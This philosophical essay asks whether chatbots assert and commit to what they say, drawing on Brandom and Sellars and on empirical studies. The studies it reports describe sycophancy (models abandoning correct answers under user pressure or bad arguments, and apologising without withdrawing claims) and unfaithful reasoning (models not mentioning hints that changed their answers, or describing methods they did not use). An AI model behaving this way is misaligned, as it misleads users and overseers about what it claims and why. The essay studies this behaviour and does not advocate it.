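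Post-training can bring in another standard. Suppose a nurse compares two replies for the developers and marks down the one that recommends Advil Cold and Flu to a patient on lithium, because the advice is dangerous and not because the words are an unlikely sequence. The algorithm then makes replies like the better one more probable. Sambrotta says that even with such feedback, the norms that guide learning remain "fundamentally statistical". This seems to confuse how a system stores a lesson with what the lesson was. The lessons a child learns from her parents are not about neurons, even though her brain presumably stores them by changing the strength of connections between neurons.

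Sambrotta's better objection is that people who correct a child do more than sort her remarks into good and bad. When a girl calls a fox a dog and her father says "No, that's a fox", he treats her as having claimed something. She can protest that it has a dog's ears, or take the claim back. The nurse need not treat anyone as having claimed anything. She could be like an inspector who removes misshapen loaves so that the bakery can adjust its ovens. When a program checks a model's sums, nobody reads the answers.

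Post-training therefore doesn't fit clearly on either side of Brandom's distinction. It can hold a model's replies to standards of truth and good reasoning, so the replies reflect more than which words tend to occur together. But trainers can apply these standards without treating the model as a party to a conversation. How to classify post-training depends largely on whether someone can learn a norm from others before being able to follow it as a norm.

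### Sellars's two kinds of rule

Sellars thought that children learn to speak in this way. In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), he distinguished rules about what one ought to do from rules about what ought to be. A rule of the first kind specifies how someone ought to act in certain circumstances. For example, if a patient on lithium asks for ibuprofen, a pharmacist ought to refer her to her doctor. To follow this rule, the pharmacist must understand it and recognise when it applies.

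A rule for what ought to be states how things should be, and those things need not understand it. One of Sellars's examples is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock does not obey this rule, but the rule implies that whoever looks after the clock ought to make sure it strikes on time.

If the rules of language were all rules for action, a child would have to understand them before she could learn to speak, and she would need a language to understand them. Sellars avoided this problem by applying the rules for action to her parents. Her speech ought to be a certain way, so they ought to encourage her when she says "green" in front of leaves and correct her when she says "red". In time her speech fits the pattern without her intending it to, which Sellars called pattern-governed behaviour. She is not yet obeying a rule, but her speech, unlike a planet's regular orbit,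 has its pattern because other people judged that pattern correct.

A language model after post-training is in much the same position. Its replies ought to be true and to follow from one another, and developers act on rules for achieving this. When the developers succeed, the replies conform to a norm *because of* the norm, even if the model doesn't grasp it. The argument against commitment contrasts following norms with conforming to statistical regularities, and so leaves out this possibility.

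Pattern-governed speech is not enough for commitment, however. Brandom denies that the toddler who says the house is on fire has made a claim, even though the toddler's speech is pattern-governed. Sellars thought that children begin as the subjects of rules for what ought to be and later become agents who act on rules of their own, including rules for teaching others to speak. A seven-year-old, for example, corrects her little brother's speech, her own and sometimes her parents'.

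Language models also correct others. They tell users that a statement is false, and developers use some models to rate the replies of other models, which puts them in the trainer's role. Training shaped this behaviour too, but that does not show that it is only pattern-governed, because parents also teach children to correct people. The girl has gone beyond her training because she applies what she learned to new cases and holds herself to it without being prompted. Models do the first fairly well, but it is much less clear that they do the second.

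Sellars's patterns also include responses to what a speaker sees, such as saying "green" in front of a leaf, and actions that follow from what she says. Brandom's "strong" inferentialism counts these as part of a word's meaning, whereas "hyper-inferentialism" counts only the relations between claims. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models trained only on text may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, and that models which also process images could fit the strong version. Someone could train such a model to say "ibuprofen" when shown a photograph of a packet. This would bring its training closer to the child's but would not settle whether the model was answerable for what it said.

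### Understanding without feeling

A system that had learned all these patterns might still feel nothing. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness animals use to find their way around, from sapience, the ability to grasp contents that stand in inferential relations. A cat is sentient but not sapient, and a thermostat is neither. Many philosophers think that only something sentient could be sapient. In *Sapience without Sentience*, Simonelli (2026) takes an inferentialist approach to language models and argues that something could be sapient without being sentient.

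Inferentialists have good reason to take this possibility seriously. If understanding the word "lithium" consists in being able to tell what follows from claims about lithium and what supports them, it is unclear what feeling would add. A pharmacist can understand the warning about ibuprofen without having taken the drug or felt anything in particular. The case is harder to make for words such as "pain", but people who have never felt a certain kind of pain can still reason well about it.

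Sambrotta replies that models lack more than sentience, because they cannot occupy the positions that make someone a participant in conversation. This reply is compatible with the view Simonelli defends, because if models cannot occupy those positions, something other than the absence of feeling excludes them.

Even if a model fully understood its words, that would not show that it was committed to them. A court interpreter understands a witness's testimony as well as anyone in the room. When she says in English "I never saw the knife", the witness is answerable for the claim and the interpreter only for the translation. A model could in principle understand everything it said and, like the interpreter, not be answerable for whether any of it was true.

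### Responding to norms and owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that language models are sensitive to norms but not responsible under them, a position between affirming and denying that they participate. A speaker is sensitive to norms if it tracks them and adjusts when it has broken them. It is responsible under norms if it also recognises that they bind it and accepts its claims as its own commitments.

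In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and mentions the replica tower there. Leighton counts this as real participation in language because the model responds to what the user says and repairs a misunderstanding. On this view, the model's outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning that they can serve as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the model.

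Leighton thinks the model lacks several connected abilities: recognising a claim as its own, admitting an error as its own, grasping that the reasons it gives are a defence, and bearing blame. As evidence, he describes a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia and apologises when a user corrects it, but may say Sydney again in a new conversation. Models can also write out reasoning for one course of action, then write out reasoning for the opposite in a new conversation, and nothing pushes them to reconcile the two.

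How much Leighton's example proves depends on who is speaking. If the speaker is the thread, as Chalmers proposes, then the two conversations have different speakers, and neither is responsible for what the other said. The example is good evidence that a model has no single set of commitments across all its conversations. It is weaker evidence against commitments within one conversation, where the model can correct Sydney to Canberra and keep to the correction.

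Leighton also argues that to own a piece of reasoning, a system would have to identify it as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says later, and take responsibility for any conflict by defending, revising or withdrawing something. Developers could build much of this. For example, a product could keep a list of the claims it had made to a patient, check each new answer against the list, and tell her when it withdrew one. Leighton anticipates this response, arguing that retrieving a claim is not the same as owning it and that present systems treat old claims as optional text.

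Leighton would therefore need to say what ownership adds to a system that reliably did all this. If it adds self-conscious awareness, commitment depends on something like sentience, and an inferentialist such as Simonelli could ask why. If it adds only being answerable to others, commitment depends partly on other people. Leighton calls the gap conceptual rather than an engineering deficiency, but also limits the claim to current architectures. These statements are consistent if the difference between tracking a norm and owning it is conceptual, but which of the two a given system does is a matter of fact. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) challenged a single answer from Claude Sonnet and reached a similarly limited conclusion, that the model talked coherently about revising its position but did not "cleanly own withdrawals".

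### Whether treating a model as committed makes it so

If being answerable depends partly on other people, the way they treat a model might make up for what it lacks. Brandom holds that commitments and entitlements exist only because people treat one another as having them. People already ask chatbots for reasons, remind them of what they said earlier and demand corrections. One could conclude that chatbots have commitments for the same reason that anyone does.

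The example of companies makes this conclusion more plausible than it first sounds. An airline can be committed to refunding its passengers because passengers, staff and courts treat it as something that can make a promise and keep it. The airline has no feelings, and nobody could discover its commitment by examining its physical assets.

But people can mistakenly treat something as answerable. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a child. The court followed the procedure for holding someone responsible, but that did not make the sow responsible. Leighton similarly argues that if treatment alone determined what symbols represent, anything a community treated as describing the world would describe it.

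Leighton's solution is to ask what people are *entitled* to treat as describing the world. They are entitled to treat something this way only if they can challenge it in public, they withdraw it when it proves wrong, and observations and failed actions can count against it. A chatbot's warning about ibuprofen can meet these conditions when pharmacists challenge it, check it against blood tests and withdraw it if necessary. The warning would then have a place in the practice, but the pharmacists would do all the challenging, checking and withdrawing, just as surveyors do all the correcting of a map they keep up to date.

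Brandom also allows that people can be mistaken about one another's commitments, so a chatbot isn't committed to what it says just because people treat it as committed. They must also be right to do so. Critics argue that they are not, for reasons concerning sanctions, lasting identity and reciprocity.

#### Sanctions

In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we can teach them by praise, blame, reward or punishment. For example, a woman who blames her flatmate for eating her leftovers hopes to stop him doing it again. Sambrotta argues that machines cannot suffer or enjoy anything, so they cannot appreciate a punishment as a punishment, and people blame their makers and owners instead.

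Some sanctions, however, change what someone is entitled to do without causing pain. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom imagines a tribe in which only people who carry a certain kind of leaf may enter a hut. The tribe could beat someone who enters without one, or it could rule that he may no longer attend the weekly festival. A pharmacist who stops accepting a chatbot's unsupported claims about painkillers imposes a sanction of the second kind. If she tells the chatbot so, it may start giving a source for each claim.

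The airline is also a problem for Sambrotta, since it cannot suffer either. One could reply that the people who run it can suffer, and that they will change its policy to avoid a fine or a scandal. A chatbot is not made up of people, though people build and run it. The more important difference seems to be that blame is supposed to work by making the flatmate see that he did something wrong, while retraining changes a model's behaviour without any such recognition, even if it may do so more reliably. If so, the sanctions objection rests on the kind of ownership Leighton describes, and whether machines can suffer is a side issue.

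#### Lasting identity

A claim can cause trouble days after it is made. If a pharmacist tells a patient that a cold remedy is safe for her, and she later finds that it contains ibuprofen, she can go back to the same pharmacist. If a chatbot told her, a new conversation might have no record of the first, and the company may have replaced the model.

This is a serious difficulty for holding the model to its claims, but a less serious one if the speaker is the thread. The patient can reopen Monday's conversation and point to the mistake, and the chatbot can withdraw it in a later reply. Commitment also doesn't require the speaker to remember. A pharmacist with amnesia would still be answerable for the advice in her notes, and she could correct it once someone showed them to her. Her case is easier because she is plainly the same person who wrote the notes, whereas the thread exists only as long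 as somebody keeps the transcript. The objection limits how long a chatbot's commitments could last, but it does not show that a chatbot could have none.

#### Reciprocity

In Brandom's game, every player keeps score of what every other player is committed to. Someone who is scored by others but keeps no score herself is more like an object in the game than a player. Brandom takes from Hegel the idea that people have their standing as players by recognising one another, so a chatbot could be committed to what it says only if it also treated the patient as committed.

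Chatbots can do something like this. Suppose a patient says that she takes nothing except lithium, then mentions her water tablets, some of which can raise lithium levels. A good chatbot would point out that the two statements conflict and ask which is right. But chatbots also tend to give way to users. The model that Ying and colleagues tested sometimes dropped a correct answer when the user claimed expertise and favoured a wrong one. A chatbot that withdrew its claims whenever a user objected would not be acting as a scorekeeper, because it would not be holding the user to anything.

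Better training might fix that, but recognition also has to be mutual. If a colleague tells the pharmacist that she has contradicted herself, she owes him an explanation. A patient who has contradicted herself to a chatbot can close the window without wronging it, though she owes herself, and perhaps her doctor, an accurate account of her medicines. As long as people do not think they owe a chatbot reasons, they are not treating it as a full participant, even if they demand reasons from it. For anyone who thinks that such treatment creates standing, this is a greater obstacle than the inability to suffer, because the treatment itself is incomplete.

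People might come to feel that they owe an explanation to an assistant they have worked with for years. Defenders of the argument from treatment would then have to say whether these people had given the assistant a new standing or had made the same kind of mistake as the court at Falaise.

### What a chatbot does when it seems to assert something

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Assertion is a speech act, an action people perform by speaking, such as promising or giving an order. Several accounts of chatbot assertion disagree about whether anyone asserts anything when a chatbot produces the sentence "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels", and if so, who does.

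Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI Assertion*, set two conditions for being an asserter. Its outputs must have the function of describing things, and others must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained has trouble meeting the first condition, since its outputs serve only to continue a text. Post-training for accuracy could give them a descriptive function. Whether the model could then meet the second condition depends on whether a sanction must matter to its recipient. Sambrotta accepts both conditions but adds a third, that an asserter must respond to norms of inference as norms.

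Asserting also requires a purpose, and some critics deny that models have purposes of their own. They argue that a human adviser can be wrong either by mistake or deliberately, while a machine either works or malfunctions. Kant drew a related contrast between a watch, whose purpose comes from the watchmaker, and an organism, which maintains itself. But it is not clear that language models are incapable of deliberate error. Ying and colleagues found that the activations behind a model's sycophantic answers differed from those behind its other answers, which would be surprising if the sycophantic answers were ordinary errors. The tendency to please users came from training, though, so the critics can still deny that the purpose is the model's own.

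Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, place chatbots between asserters and things that assert nothing, and compare them to children in the early stages of learning a language, such as a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want". Sambrotta objects that the child is partly sensitive to norms of inference, whereas models respond to norms about which words occur together. If post-training can hold models to standards of truth, this objection is too quick. A different weakness in the comparison is that adults treat the child's attempts as the beginnings of assertion partly because she will soon be answerable for what she says, but a chatbot's weights do not change as it talks to people.

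A chatbot might instead assert things on someone else's behalf. When a representative announces a council's decision, the council makes the announcement through her. Green and Michel (2022) extend this idea of speech by proxy to machines in *What Might Machines Mean?*. They imagine a robot police officer that decides whether to fine a speeding driver or just warn him, and hold that it performs a speech act when it tells him its decision.

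Sambrotta objects that a proxy needs a principal, and that in ordinary conversations with chatbots nobody clearly fills that role. The objection seems right about a general-purpose assistant, whose maker has not decided what to say about lithium and usually warns users that its answers may be wrong. But it seems wrong about a chatbot that explains refunds on an airline's website, because the airline has a refund policy and passengers reasonably take the chatbot to be stating it. The proxy account therefore fits some products much better than others, even if they all run the same model.

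Mallory's fictionalism treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe. According to Sambrotta's summary, the outputs are props that prompt users to imagine that someone is asserting something. Users can still learn facts this way, since people often use make-believe to convey them. Someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy pretends that the country is a boot, and the listener learns where Lecce is. In the same way, a patient could learn something true about ibuprofen by imagining that someone was warning her.

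She might object that she was not pretending and threw away her ibuprofen because of a real warning. This objection is not decisive, because people who talk about the heel of Italy do not notice themselves pretending either. But they would readily agree that Italy is not a boot, while many users would not agree that the chatbot has told them nothing. Fictionalists have to say that these users are mistaken about what they are doing.

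Sambrotta combines the fictional account with an idea of Austin's. Someone without the authority to conduct a wedding can say all the right words, but nobody gets married. Sambrotta suggests that chatbots produce "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but lack a speaker who could take on the commitment.

These accounts differ on what happens when a chatbot recommends Advil Cold and Flu and then takes it back. If the chatbot can really assert things, it has withdrawn its own claim. If it is at an early stage of learning to assert things, the withdrawal is like a small child saying "sorry" before she knows what an apology is. If it is a proxy, it has withdrawn the company's claim, and the patient can expect the company to stand by the correction. If the conversation is make-believe, a character has changed its mind but nobody has withdrawn a claim, so the patient should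 ask a pharmacist.

### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject an assumption all these accounts share, that a chatbot's sentences have meaning. They argue that a speaker's words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if she has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. If they are right, a chatbot has not said anything, so there is nothing for it to be committed to.

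Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. If they are right, her intention determines what "bat" meant when she said it, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural.

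They generalise from this to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and people could use it in endlessly many ways. Conventions fix what it means in a given language, but the speaker's intentions determine which conventions she is following. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. These intentions need not be conscious. To mean the flying animal by "bat", a speaker only needs to have a concept of that animal which explains why she said the word.

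Several of their reasons for denying that models have even such implicit intentions concern how models process text. A model receives tokens, which do not always correspond to words. It represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about tokens.

The claim about "bat" holds only for the first step. Attention then brings in the surrounding words, so the activations can differ between the two uses, as they can for "lithium" in a question about tablets and in one about batteries. The claim about training is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. These replies weaken the case that models couldn't have intentions, but they do not show that models have them.

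Others reject the premise that meaning requires such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen, who imagine a student called Lucy. She first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Kurt Gödel. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may pick up words from its training text in the same way.

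Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, because he does not intend to use the name as others do. They conclude that Lucy must at least intend to follow other people's usage. The aardvark's owner does fail to refer to the emperor, but that is because he has started a new use of the name. It doesn't follow that someone who never starts a new use needs a further intention to keep to the old one. A chatbot that writes about ibuprofen as pharmacists do has not started a new use of the word.

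Leighton adds that maps and diagrams have content without having intentions. Someone might scribble "It's raining" without meaning to tell anyone anything, and a passer-by could still read the note and take an umbrella. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a chatbot's outputs, and they try to explain why the outputs nevertheless seem meaningful. For a patient who learns about ibuprofen this way, it seems to matter little whether the sentence has a literal meaning or merely lets her find something out.

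The difference between a sentence having a meaning and a speaker being answerable for it matters more. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, and proposes studying assertion and commitment rather than reference. If the chatbot's sentence about lithium gets its meaning from the pharmacists and patients who use those words, so does the sentence on the leaflet. Unlike the leaflet, the chatbot will produce an answer when a patient asks it why.

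## What happens when models are asked for their reasons

A chatbot that can explain why a patient on lithium should avoid ibuprofen might still drop the warning as soon as the patient doubts it. On the status reading, a speaker with standing must keep a claim when the objections to it are bad and withdraw it when they are good. She must also be able to say why she made the claim, and to follow what other people are committed to while disagreeing with them. Researchers have tested language models on all of these abilities, though few had Sellars or Brandom in mind.

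### Keeping and withdrawing a claim

In the usual experiment, a model answers a question, someone objects, and the model answers again. The simplest measure is how often the answer changes, but this doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving up a right answer. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of one model discuss multiple-choice questions and compared the majority answer before and after. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but discussion turned 8.46% of Llama's correct majorities into wrong ones, compared with 2.15% of Sonnet's. Across 6,925 debates among copies of various models, sticking to the first vote would have been worse overall, preserving 251 correct answers but losing 804 corrections.

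Pressure alone often changes the answers of very small models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, in which the objections ranged from simple disagreement to emotional appeals. When the models were right, pushback moved them to a wrong answer 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When they were wrong, the same pushback moved them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. If several answers are possible, part of this gap is to be expected, because any change makes a right answer wrong but only one change corrects a wrong answer. Even so, objecting to every answer would cause more errors than it corrected unless the models were wrong at least about three quarters of the time.

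DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, was better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that when a user asked "Are you sure?", the model gave way on 27.0% of the questions it had answered correctly and 60.1% of those it had answered wrongly. A casually confident rebuttal raised these figures to 69.5% and 97.2%. Across the models in the study, rebuttals with more reasoning were more persuasive, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

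*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of pressure. The researchers had models argue for wrong answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, then showed each argument to a model that had answered correctly, without suggesting that anybody disagreed with it. The most stable of the seven models, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these figures may overstate how easily bad arguments mislead the same models in ordinary use. The test also included no sound arguments against wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would have got a perfect score.

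Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether four small models resisted pressure and whether they responded to evidence. When a model answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note with evidence for the right answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%, so a model can resist pressure fairly well and still respond to evidence. Some of the corrections required little reasoning, since a note about a concerto might name its composer.

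Presenting the same note as the user's opinion made all four models less likely to correct themselves. This could be a mistake, because the evidence had not changed, or it could be sensible, because a reference work usually deserves more trust than a stranger.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama-3.1-8B 32.9 percentage points less likely to give up its correct answers, but also about 50 points less likely to correct its wrong ones. Training models on both kinds of case at once mostly avoided this trade-off, though not for every model and set of questions. Many of the same parts of the network drove both behaviours. Training a chatbot to stand by its lithium warning could therefore make it worse at admitting that some other warning was wrong. Sinha (2026) tested seven widely used assistants in *SycoBench-600*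 and similarly found that a model's willingness to update does not guarantee that it accepts the right corrections.

Disagreement alone can be a reason to reconsider. If a colleague asks a pharmacist "Are you sure?", she has a reason to check the label again, even if he hasn't said what he thinks is wrong. But if she changes her advice, it should be because of what the label says.

The best evidence on whether models respond this way comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversation with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. In one task, a model had to follow two counters through a series of updates and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. The model could check its answer by working through the updates again.

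Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out numerical work in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six polite kinds of pushback, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of the replies with written work ended with the right answer. After a mild expression of doubt, Sonnet was 65 percentage points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was 16.5 points more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one when a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion. Almost all of its replies without written work switched to the user's side.

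Sonnet seems to have treated an objection as a reason to check, and Haiku as a reason to agree. This is close to the distinction the status reading needs, but it is easy to draw here because a model can redo the sum. A chatbot reconsidering its warning about ibuprofen has no sum to redo and, without a reference work, can only recall what it learned about the drug and the kidneys.

How firmly a model keeps to its answer depends on the kind of objection it meets. Huang and Zhang also asked models for moral verdicts on 240 short stories. A user's contrary opinion affected GPT-5 mini the most, changing its verdict in an extra 38.1% of cases, while a mild challenge to its answer changed only an extra 4.7%. Haiku 4.5 was affected more by the mild challenge (21.7%) than by the contrary opinion (13.1%). Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5. A pharmacist who tested a chatbot with one kind of objection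 would therefore learn little about how it handles another.

Sources can mislead models too. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong answers to right ones, while rebuttals with citations produced the most changes from right to wrong. A speaker who can't tell a good source from something that looks like one will give up claims she was entitled to keep.

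Models also seem to reconsider poorly when nobody objects. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared people with five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as they revised their own answers under the same instructions. People's revisions added information about the right answer, while the models' revisions added none on objective tasks and lost some on a subjective one. Li and colleagues found that newer reasoning models ended with fewer correct answers after revising privately than after debating with copies of themselves.

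#### Apologies that withdraw nothing

A scorekeeper has to notice when a speaker withdraws a claim, which is difficult with a model because it can apologise or side with the user without changing its claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports on 32,340 replies from 14 models to six kinds of challenge, such as "That's baseless" and "You're not qualified to advise on this". The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise took their side in 85% of replies, but kept the original claim in 65%. They explicitly apologised in 33% of replies, and in 59% of those the claim did not change. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

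"I apologise for the confusion" is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has taken back its warning about ibuprofen. People also say sorry without conceding anything. When users challenged health advice, models referred them to a doctor or another outside authority in 57% of replies. But if a chatbot says "Ask your doctor" without confirming or withdrawing its warning, the patient has to work out whether the warning still stands.

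Alnasser and colleagues did not mark the original answers as right or wrong, so their figures describe how models respond but not how often the models should have changed their answers. The labels are also uncertain, because another model assigned most of them and two people judging whether a claim had been kept, softened, dropped or replaced agreed only 69% of the time.

### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

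As MacFarlane objected, Brandom's score does not record why a speaker made a claim. But people often ask a speaker for her reasons to learn what she would say in a slightly different case, and they can't learn that from a reason that had no effect on her answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025,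 and later ones may do better.

Another test compares a model's explanation with what happens inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When they asked it how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the way the model had done it.

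An explanation given after an answer can at most report what caused the answer, but reasoning written beforehand may be a cause, because the model draws on that text as it continues. Researchers can test this by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Huang and Zhang did this with the moral stories by giving models either a bare verdict or a verdict with a rationale that the same model had written, then adding a user's contrary opinion. The rationale reduced the effect of that opinion by only about 3 percentage points on average. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, had much of the same effect. For most models, then, the content of the argument seems to have mattered less than the presence of text that looked like an argument.

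The counting task gave a different result. Pushback made Sonnet 4.6 abandon its earlier answer in an extra 4% to 6% of cases when that answer included a complete and correct calculation, and in an extra 17% to 32% when it gave just the final number and the verdict. A calculation with an error in one round also made Sonnet less likely to give up the wrong answer it supported when users challenged it. Sonnet still corrected such answers in 57% of replies to one challenge and 38% to another, but it abandoned correct calculations in only 6% and 4%. The content of the reasoning clearly made a difference, and Sonnet was doing some checking of its own. However, the benefit of a correct calculation was uncertain on a fresh set of problems, so this may not be a general habit even for Sonnet.

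#### People misreport their reasons too

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then, by sleight of hand, gave them the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen it.

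Models are also more likely to accept a position when told it was theirs. Nikeghbal and colleagues repeated their experiment with a note saying that the model itself had produced the bad argument in an earlier session. GPT-5.1 then abandoned 30.4% of its correct answers, compared with 23.4% without the note, and Qwen3.5-4B abandoned 83.0%, compared with 64.3%. The note was true in a sense, but the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answer. A person could reply that she remembered the conversation and had only been playing devil's advocate, but the model had no record of it and had to rely on what the researchers said.

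These comparisons make it hard to exclude models from the space of reasons simply because their explanations are inaccurate, since the same rule would exclude many human choices. But people's mistakes about why they chose a pair of stockings do not show that they are equally wrong about why they recommend a medicine. A pharmacist who has just looked up a drug interaction usually knows that she did. To compare her fairly with a chatbot, researchers would have to ask both about decisions they had thought through, and the stocking experiment did not involve such decisions.

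The significance of a mismatch between a chatbot's stated reason and the real cause of its answer depends on that cause. If a chatbot recalled the interaction between lithium and ibuprofen from thousands of pages about lithium, but explained its warning by describing the kidneys, the patient still has a sound reason to avoid ibuprofen, and the chatbot would probably have given the same warning on another day. If it warned her because she had hinted that she expected a warning, the same explanation would conceal that a different hint might have produced the opposite advice. She could still check what it said about the kidneys, but its willingness to give that reason would be no evidence that the reason kept its advice from changing.

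### Keeping track of what others believe

A pharmacist whose patient thinks ibuprofen is safe with lithium has to remember both that he believes this and that it is false. In Brandom's terms, she attributes a commitment to him without endorsing it. If she forgot his belief, she might not think to ask whether he had already taken some ibuprofen.

In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models with 13,000 questions. In one kind of question, the user states a belief and asks the model whether they hold it. If a patient says "I believe that ibuprofen lowers lithium levels. Do I believe that ibuprofen lowers lithium levels?", the correct answer is yes. GPT-4o answered such questions correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from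 over 90% to 14.4%.

The models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone other than the user. The newer ones were right about 95% of the time when asked about a third person's belief, compared with 62.6% for the user's. They can therefore usually separate what someone believes from what is true. One explanation for the gap is that developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and a false statement that begins "I believe" triggers a correction even when the user asked about something else.

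This explanation does not excuse the failure. A model that replies "No, ibuprofen raises lithium levels" is right about the drug but wrong about what the patient believes. It has reported its own commitment instead of hers. Suzgun and colleagues also found that most models did not reliably grasp that knowledge requires truth. A model that does not apply this requirement could not reliably use the word "knows" to keep score. Developers have since replaced the models in the study with more capable ones, which may make these errors less often.

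A model may also pass tests like these without using anyone's beliefs. *I don't Believe they Reason about Beliefs* (Lenci, 2024) describes experiments that controlled for this in older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models read stories in which the characters' beliefs determined how a remark should be interpreted, such as whether it was ironic. The researchers then asked the same questions without the story, or with a neutral one. If a model calls a remark ironic in every version, its answer doesn't show whether it followed the characters' beliefs. The same control would help test whether a chatbot was tracking what a patient had told it.

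### Keeping score on one conversation

The large experiments count answers to short questions, and few of them follow what a model's claims commit it to over several replies. Muhammad did this by hand for a single conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025 and published the result in a student journal. The question was whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad found four commitments in the first reply:

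- Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can give "genuine comfort" to isolated or anxious people.
- They also carry real risks, including dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
- A ban would be disproportionate, and governments should regulate companions instead, for example with age limits and safeguards.

The freedom and the comfort support the last commitment. The risks count against it, but according to the reply, they are manageable. If someone undermined the claim about comfort, a scorekeeper would therefore expect the case against a ban to weaken.

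Muhammad first challenged the reply by changing the vocabulary, using a second prompt to ask Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that dependency could harm users' ability to form real relationships, that companies might exploit loneliness for profit, and that selling intimacy raised troubling questions. It said these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but did not justify a ban, noting that governments regulate social media, gaming and dating apps without banning them.

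Muhammad thinks these new commitments should have cast doubt on the old ones. If companies manipulate lonely people into using their products, it is less clear that those people are choosing freely. The comparison with social media also needs support, because someone could say that governments are too lenient there too. These are good objections, but Muhammad did not put them to Claude. In Brandom's game a player keeps her entitlement until someone challenges her, so the exchange shows only that Claude did not volunteer a defence of the comparison, not whether it could have given one.

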